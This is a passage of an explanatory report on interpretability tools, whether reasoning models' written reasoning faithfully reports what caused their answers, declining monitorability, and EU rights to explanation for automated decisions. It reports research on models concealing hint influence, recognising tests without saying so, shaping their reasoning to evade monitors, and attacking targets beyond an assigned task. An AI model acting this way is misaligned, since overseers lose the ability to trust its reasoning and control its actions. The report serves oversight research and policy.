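The evidence is better here than for most behaviours because the researchers could chart each feature over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They also tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed those for 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Even in this easy case, they mislabelled several features at first. For example, they mistook a feature for adding 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. As they point out, telling apart dozens of features related to refusing requests must be much harder.

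### Do these tools beat simpler ones?

Sparse autoencoders take more resources than simpler methods, so they should be able to do something those methods can't. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers trained detectors on some prompts and tested them on others that used unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They expected autoencoder features to do well, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

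The autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. The team therefore made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that autoencoders occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers admit that they repeatedly mistook promising results for real advantages. The advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare with.

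A 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raises a more worrying doubt about whether the features are real. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a tool has found the concepts a model uses. This also applies to transcoders, which are trained in a similar way, so experiments like the California swap are more important than the error figures.

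These results are a good reason to use a probe when the developer knows what it wants to detect. They are less relevant to finding unknown problems, because an auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, has no labelled examples to train a probe on.

Later work has mostly gone in that direction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so a description that omits something important lowers their reward. But nothing in the training rewards a description for being true or easy to understand. Even a fluent description therefore needs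 checking, and the researchers checked theirs by other methods.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for a release decision because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with real users. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents with the alternatives on a benchmark in which they had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

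*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes another technique, the J-lens, which lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point. These can include reasoning that never appears in its output. Three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* a version that picks out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. Because these tools change quickly, an audit report should record which version the auditors used.

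Finding a problem with these tools is more informative than finding nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if a search with their methods found nothing, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that a search would detect it one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%.

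### Are single neurons understandable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the evidence that first persuaded the field of superposition, and he now thinks he misread it. He examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, the most generous measure counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

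He attributes the change to better tools and better-designed networks. He also argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

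Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a rough figure from a preliminary audit. It depends on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the ship *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and to other voyages, and a stricter researcher might count those as separate functions.

In November, his colleagues gave more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

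The 95% figure is impressive, but it makes the description sound more precise than it is. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 100, and that the 95% holds both for those passages and for the rest. Among 10,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but wrongly pick out 495 others. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

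*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. Although the questions are unrelated, in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", as in John the Ripper and St John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

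Two teams at Anthropic have published rather different assessments. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were clearly better than neurons on all their measures. The other team's newer result has support from outside Anthropic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons directly and found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Their comparison is not quite the same as the 2025 one, which used transcoders rather than autoencoders.

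Critics have focused on whether the findings hold for larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their private models.

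MIT Technology Review also quoted two sceptics, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. A developer could know what almost every neuron does and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produced an output. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, a reply of 300 tokens would involve about 3.8 million activations, and an explanation has to show how they combined. Still, the new evidence seems strong enough to reject the old view that single neurons are mostly meaningless. If it holds up for larger models, developers could avoid the cost of training a replacement model and the doubt about whether it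 works in the same way as the original.

Neurons are not yet a better safety tool than the alternatives. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind found for autoencoders. Neurons were more useful for investigation, where they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into a model and hidden. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear only to hide it. This matters for a developer that relies on unlearning before it releases a model's weights, because it can't recall the weights if someone recovers the knowledge.

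### What a developer can support today

A developer can find some of the features behind an output and test some hypotheses about them, but cannot give a complete account of even one reply from a large model. A feature that clearly affects an output may still be a minor cause of it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that researchers had trained to favour certain habits, including putting chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for these habits changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph of the model's computation showed stronger paths to "chocolate" that did not pass through those features.

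The company investigating the reply to the teenager should begin with its ordinary records, which may show that a filter was off or that the account had an adult's settings. If they don't explain the reply, it might examine the model and report:

> Our interpretability tools show that the model gave this reply because it took the user for an adult.

None of the methods described here could justify that sentence. With a probe for the user's age and a few days of experiments, the company might be able to write this instead (the results are invented):

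> A probe trained on 2,000 labelled conversations classed this user as an adult. We generated 50 new replies to the same conversation, and 9 referred the user to a crisis service. When we shifted the model's activations towards "under 18", 43 of 50 replies did. Shifts of the same size in 20 random directions never produced more than 12 referrals. The model's estimate of the user's age therefore affected this reply. We do not know how the model formed that estimate, what else affected the reply, or whether the result holds for other conversations.

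The random shifts are a control, like the dead salmon. Without them, a reader could not tell whether the direction for age mattered or whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the reply. The report also gives the company a change to try, making the model more cautious when it is unsure of a user's age, and a way to measure whether the change worked.

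## Explaining an output from the model's written reasoning

The company investigating the dangerous reply to the teenager has a source of evidence that is easier to use than probes or attribution graphs. Most leading models write intermediate text before they answer, usually called a chain of thought, and the developer can read it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning trains OpenAI's models to produce this text, and thereby to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

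A model's written reasoning may omit or misstate the real cause of its answer. Training mainly rewards good answers, and a model can earn that reward whether or not its reasoning reports what produced them. Haiku gave its false account of adding two numbers after it had the answer, whereas written reasoning comes before the answer and can affect it. That order makes the reasoning look like an explanation, as do its ordinary language and its frequent weighing of alternatives. If the company reads "The user is probably an adult writing a short story" just above the dangerous reply, it will be tempted to stop looking for the cause.

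### What the text does for the model

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes something. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the text as scratch paper. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042.

A tester can check whether the model used those numbers by changing 282 to 292 and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 4,052, the model relied on the written figure. If the answer is still 4,042, the model did not need that line, because it either corrected the error or reached the answer another way.

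Some of the written reasoning may not affect the answer. A tester can often delete a sentence like "Let me think about this carefully" and get the same answer. A model may also reach an answer early and then write a justification for it, which nobody can detect from the text alone. Written reasoning is most reliable as evidence when the model couldn't do the task without it. A short reply to a distressed teenager probably isn't such a task, so the company should test the sentence about the adult writer before relying on it. It could change that sentence to say that the user is 14, generate 50 replies from each version and compare them.

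### The hint test

Researchers plant a cause for a model's answer and measure how often the written reasoning omits it. Suppose a tester has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

1. The tester asks each question and records the answer.
2. The tester asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C".
3. The tester keeps only the questions where the answer moves to the hinted option. Suppose there are 300.
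4. The tester reads the reasoning for those 300 and counts how often it mentions the hint. Suppose it does so 75 times.

The rate is 75 out of 300, or 25%. It excludes the other 700 questions because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer, so there was no influence to report in the reasoning. With 300 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 30%.

A careful tester also allows for chance, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. Suppose another 40 answers moved to the two options that were neither the first answer nor the hinted one. That averages 20 per option, so about 20 of the 300 moves to the hinted option probably happened by chance too. If the reasoning didn't mention the hint in those 20 cases, the corrected rate is 75 out of 280, or 27%.

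The definition of a "mention" matters more than this correction. A keyword search would count "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" as a mention of the hint, but a strict reader might not, because the wording implies that the hint had no influence on the answer.

### What the test found in 2025

Anthropic made the test well known with a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which covered two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and six kinds of hint. Three were fairly innocent: a professor's opinion, an answer attributed to the model's own earlier reply, and a visual mark on the correct options in a set of examples. The other three involved something improper: the answer in the question's metadata, the answer in the code that would grade the model, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

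When Claude used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. The rate for R1 was 39%. For improper hints, the rates fell to 20% and 29%, so the reasoning was less informative in the cases a developer would most want to know about.

The faithful reasoning also tended to be shorter than the unfaithful reasoning, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a similar result from other researchers. Length and apparent thoroughness are therefore no sign that a chain of thought is complete.

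### Measurements on newer models

Before 2026, most tests of whether models disclose the hints they follow covered proprietary models or a single open-weight family. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight models and 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%. The answer mentioned the hint in the remaining third.

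The reasoning therefore appears to disclose the hint's influence far more often than in Anthropic's study, but the figures aren't comparable, because the newer study used different models and hints and counted keywords, which is a generous standard. Its comparison between the reasoning and the answer is more useful, since the same standard applies to both. It shows that someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the hint's influence.

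The gap varied widely between models and kinds of hint. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases, against 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but they acknowledged unethical hints only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested 15 open-weight models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, likewise found that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue reaches the model. A single faithfulness rate is therefore of little use unless the developer also publishes the hints.

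The most detailed recent figures for the leading proprietary models come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The tests measure "monitorability", here meaning how well a second model can work out what Astra did, and why, from what it wrote. Some of the tests resemble the hint test. OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and asks the second model whether the change influenced the answer.

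The score is the share of influenced answers that the second model catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. If these shares are 80% and 90%, the score is 0.72. A model that flagged every answer would score zero because it would clear none of the uninfluenced ones.

Astra's reasoning scored lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote none or almost none. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, at least for longer texts.

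Some of it remained in a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, where the planted cue shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. This is the failure that the company in the teenager's case should worry about, because the reasoning would look like a complete explanation. Oddly, Astra's final answers in that test cited the cue more often than its predecessor's did, so reading only the reasoning is also a mistake.

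### Why researchers want reasoning to stay readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who come from several rival laboratories and outside organisations, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for protecting written reasoning. They accept that reading a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does, but think it promising because a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

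Written reasoning can help outside testers interpret a model's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks, and it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra's reasoning always addressed what the assignment allowed, yet Astra often went beyond it. From the actions alone, AISI could not have told whether Astra had overlooked the limits.

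Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting contained reasoning about being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Those rates would have looked more reassuring if Apollo had not read the reasoning.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply to some of this. It regards a model's underlying good behaviour as the main protection, and Astra did better than its predecessor on the company's tests of whether models respect security and safety limits. Many highly destructive actions are also obvious without reading the model's reasoning. But OpenAI concedes that it isn't always possible to tell from a model's actions whether poor work was deliberate or an honest mistake. Actions are even less informative in a conversation with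 a teenager, where the only action is the reply that needs explaining.

### What makes it less readable

If a developer penalises alarming sentences in a model's reasoning during training, the model may stop writing them but continue the behaviour. The reasoning would then look better but be less useful as evidence, so developers have good reason to exclude it from the reward.

That may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra became much better at controlling its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on. Reasoning that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. OpenAI measures this control by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%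 and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but the reassurance in the title no longer held six months later.

A model's written reasoning may become a shorter, private notation. Every token costs money and takes time, so developers have an incentive to reward brevity, and a model doesn't need full sentences in notes that only it uses. In an example that OpenAI published, GPT-5.5's reasoning includes "Need solve. Need perhaps no analysis?" People can still follow this, but the missing words may be the ones that give a reason. Wording can also become vaguer without becoming shorter. In one set of coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had more openly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate.

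The better a model is at solving problems in its internal activations, the less reasoning it has to write down. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes or less. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold increase is unlikely to be noise. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but the ability also affects ordinary use because Astra can leave out steps that an earlier model would have needed to write down.

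These pressures come partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity (it predicts text better). Some architecture changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

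Better prediction is a central aim of pretraining, so developers will be reluctant to give it up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading laboratory to follow OpenAI in publishing how its base models' perplexity relates to what the finished models can do without written reasoning. This seems a modest request, because it would reveal the trend but not any model's reasoning.

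AISI's assessment agrees with OpenAI's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. However, the tests of whether models can control their written reasoning rely on explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models shape that reasoning in ordinary use.

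Training might also reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer correctly 90% of the time, H(Y | R) is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits.

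The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids directly teaching the model to satisfy one.

The result is promising, but written reasoning can predict an answer without accurately reporting what caused it. In the hint test, reasoning that argues for option C and never mentions the professor still predicts C perfectly. A developer using this method would also have to run the hint test.

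### The reasoning and the summary

Users of the leading proprietary models usually see even less of the reasoning than the developer does. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the original reasoning and showed a model-written summary. Anthropic showed the original for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but began summarising long reasoning with Claude 4 in 2025.

A summary of the model's reasoning can omit a cause that the reasoning mentioned. In the worked example, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 75 of 300 cases. If the summary kept 45 of those mentions, users would learn of the hint in 15% of cases. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out. A developer can measure this loss by running the hint test on both the reasoning and the summaries, and can publish both rates.

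OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's reasoning: user experience, competition and monitoring. Raw reasoning can be long and confusing, which justifies offering a summary but not withholding the original from someone who asks. The competitive worry is more serious, because a rival could train its own model on the published reasoning and cheaply acquire some of o1's ability.

The most interesting argument for hiding a model's reasoning from users is that doing so may help keep the reasoning faithful enough to monitor. A developer that shows reasoning to the public will want it to be polite and harmless, and may train the model to make it so. Such training is the pressure most likely to make the reasoning useless as evidence. If the developer does hide the reasoning, somebody outside the company has to be able to read it.

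Access for outside testers is still patchy. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning in full, which is why so much of the independent research on faithfulness uses these models. The results may not apply to the proprietary models that most people use.

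### The European Commission's question

As part of a wider request about safety incidents, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

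The question also matters for safety. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments it makes that a system is safe enough to train or use. If the reasoning becomes less informative, those arguments weaken unless the company finds other evidence, perhaps from probes on the model's activations.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. Its *Safety overview* (2026), the short public statement released with Astra, lists the fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. In the system card, OpenAI adds that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gives no figure for the limit. The Commission should ask for one, along with results for successive models on the same tests, because otherwise nobody outside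 OpenAI will know when a model has crossed the limit.

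## Giving an affected person an explanation

A developer can study a model's activations and its written reasoning, but a rejected loan applicant sees only the refusal. European law gives that person a right to an explanation. The deployer, in this case the lender, usually has to provide it, but may know little about the model beyond what the developer chose to disclose.

### What the law requires

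The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase means. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm had disclosed a score and said it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site. An Austrian court found this was not enough for the customer to understand the score.

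The CJEU ruled that the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the firm used, and how. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result. The firm must give an explanation even if the process is complex. If the firm thinks part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

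The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender can't necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign off. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, describes a 2023 ruling that an automated credit score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear whether a written summary also counts, though an officer who reads only the summary and almost always follows it seems to be in much the same position as a lender that draws strongly on a score.

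Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human plays a meaningful part. Under *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision, if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use. A tool that only summarises applications might not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some preparatory work unless the system profiles people.

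Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this may limit the article's practical effect. Article 86 could still matter a good deal to an applicant whose lender falls outside the GDPR rule because it has a careful human reviewer.

Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from the Austrian government, told consumers that the right to an explanation would apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as lending. Article 86, which contains the right, is therefore formally in force, but a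 rejected borrower probably can't rely on it yet. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover a private lender's older system only if its design changes significantly.

Article 13, which has also moved to December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and to come with clear instructions (*Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). This duty falls on the provider of the finished system. If a software firm builds a loan tool on another company's general-purpose model, the firm must write the instructions. The model's developer owes the firm only the documentation described earlier, which has no field for test results.

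### A rejected loan application

Suppose that a lender uses a generative model to summarise loan applications. A loan officer reads the summary, refuses an application, and the applicant asks why. The lender could write this (all the details are invented):

> We refused your application for €8,000. We used your application form, your bank statements for the past 12 months and a credit report, which lists two missed payments in spring 2026. An AI model summarised these documents for our loan officer. It did not score your application or recommend a decision. The summary mentioned the missed payments and described your income as irregular. The officer checked both points against the documents and recorded the missed payments as the reason for refusing. After you wrote to us, a second officer read the documents without the summary and also refused. We then removed the missed payments from a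 copy of your file, changed nothing else and generated a new summary. A third officer, who did not know about your application, approved the loan based on that version. If the missed payments are not yours, please tell us and we will decide again.

The lender can support every statement in the letter with a document, a record or a test. An officer can check the word "irregular" against the bank statements, so the lender doesn't need to know why the model used it, and doesn't claim to. The second officer's review is meant to catch anything in the applicant's favour that the summary left out.

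The test with the third officer is the weakest part, because that officer may be more lenient. A lender that handles thousands of applications can measure how often two officers disagree about the same file. If they disagree often, one approval is weak evidence, and the lender should say so in the letter.

The lender could also give the file to the model, ask why the applicant was refused, and send her the answer:

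> The AI declined your application because it estimated that the risk of default was too high, given your irregular income and the size of the loan.

Nothing shows that this letter gives the actual reason for the decision. The model that wrote it did not make the decision and composed the reason afterwards. That reason fits the documents, but so would several others. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 was likewise a plausible explanation composed afterwards.

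The invented reason could also harm the applicant. Suppose the credit agency has confused her with somebody of the same name. She would see the mistake at once from the first letter. After reading the second, she might spend a year trying to steady her income, and the next lender would still refuse her because of the same two payments.

### What a developer can offer when the cause is unknown

Most of the first letter depends on logs, which should record the documents, the lender's instructions to the model, the exact model version, the summary and the officer's decision. *Article 13* also requires the system's instructions for use to help deployers interpret its logs. The developer can help by keeping old versions of its model available, since a test on a newer version may not show what affected the original summary. But logs can make a review look more careful than it was, because they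 may show that the officer opened the bank statements but not whether the officer read them.

Changing one input and running the model again is the method closest to what the CJEU suggested, but it can mislead because a generative model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose the model calls this applicant's income "irregular" in half its summaries, whether or not the input includes the missed payments. If the first summary used the word, a single rerun without the missed payments has a 50% chance of dropping it, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the missed payments were the cause. Running each version 20 times would probably reveal the mistake. Like deleting single words from a prompt, changing one input can also miss a real cause if another input is enough for a refusal by itself.

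Source citations link each statement in the summary to a page in the file, so the officer can check it. But *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier findings that few people inspect the sources they are given. Citations also don't reveal omissions. A summary could have a correct citation for every sentence and still leave out a letter in which the applicant's bank admits it caused the missed payments.

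A developer can also supply a confidence estimate. Language models are often overconfident, according to earlier research summarised by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Even an accurate estimate describes a group of cases. If 90% of the statements a model marks as 90% certain are correct, one in ten is wrong, and the estimate does not show which. Some studies cited in *Show me the evidence* found that stating uncertainty made people less likely to over-rely on AI, so the estimate may be worth showing to the loan officer, but it does not explain to the applicant why the lender refused her.

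A published behaviour rule, such as one against inferring ethnicity from names, would give an applicant a standard to cite in a complaint, but it would not explain what happened to her application. The lender could test whether the model follows the rule by changing only the names on several hundred applications and comparing the model's summaries. The lender should also disclose the relevant parts of its own instructions to the model, which may affect the summary more than the developer's general rules do.

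### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The largest recent study on lending suggests that more explanation can make people worse at spotting a bad decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions, three of them wrong, as if they were the applicant. One group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, while the others saw more about how it reached its decisions.

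The group with the data overview judged 82% of the decisions correctly. The other groups did 3 to 7 percentage points worse, and those who saw the exact decision rule did worst. In one case, the algorithm had refused someone with an income of £280,000 because it did not take income into account. The refusal was challenged by 51% of people with the data overview, but by only about 31% of those who saw the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of whether the rule made sense. People who saw more of the algorithm's logic were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

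The study used a simple decision tree as its algorithm. Every group got some explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than nothing, but it shows that a lender shouldn't judge its letters by whether customers say they are helpful.

Palod and colleagues tested explanations from generative models on 125 high school graduates in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to very hard science and mathematics problems.

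| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| **An argument that the answer was right** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| **The model's written reasoning** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| **A summary of that reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| **Arguments for and against the answer** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

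The paper's abstract calls written reasoning "persuasive but not informative", which seems too harsh. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides look most promising for catching errors, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a seven-point gap.

The ratings are more worrying. People rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, even though a model that had no part in producing the answers wrote them. The written reasoning of the model that did produce the answers was rated helpful 56.5% of the time. A rejected loan applicant might well also prefer an explanation that the lender made up.

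Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% of questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. People with explanations also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, up from 27.5% with the prediction alone. Those shown the predicted probabilities instead of an explanation answered 47% correctly, no better than with the prediction alone. The reported statistics suggest that only about 80 to 90 people did this task, but the effect is large. The figures also imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than if they had always agreed with it.

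The difference probably arises because people can check an LSAT explanation against the question, whereas few high school graduates can check an argument about advanced physics. A loan officer who has the bank statements is closer to the LSAT case. The applicant can check whether she missed a payment, but not whether two missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan.

### Should the law bar opaque models from important decisions?

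BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they have no insight into why it was made. It wants meaningful explanations in every case. The European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Together, these positions seem to imply that some systems should be banned from making such decisions.

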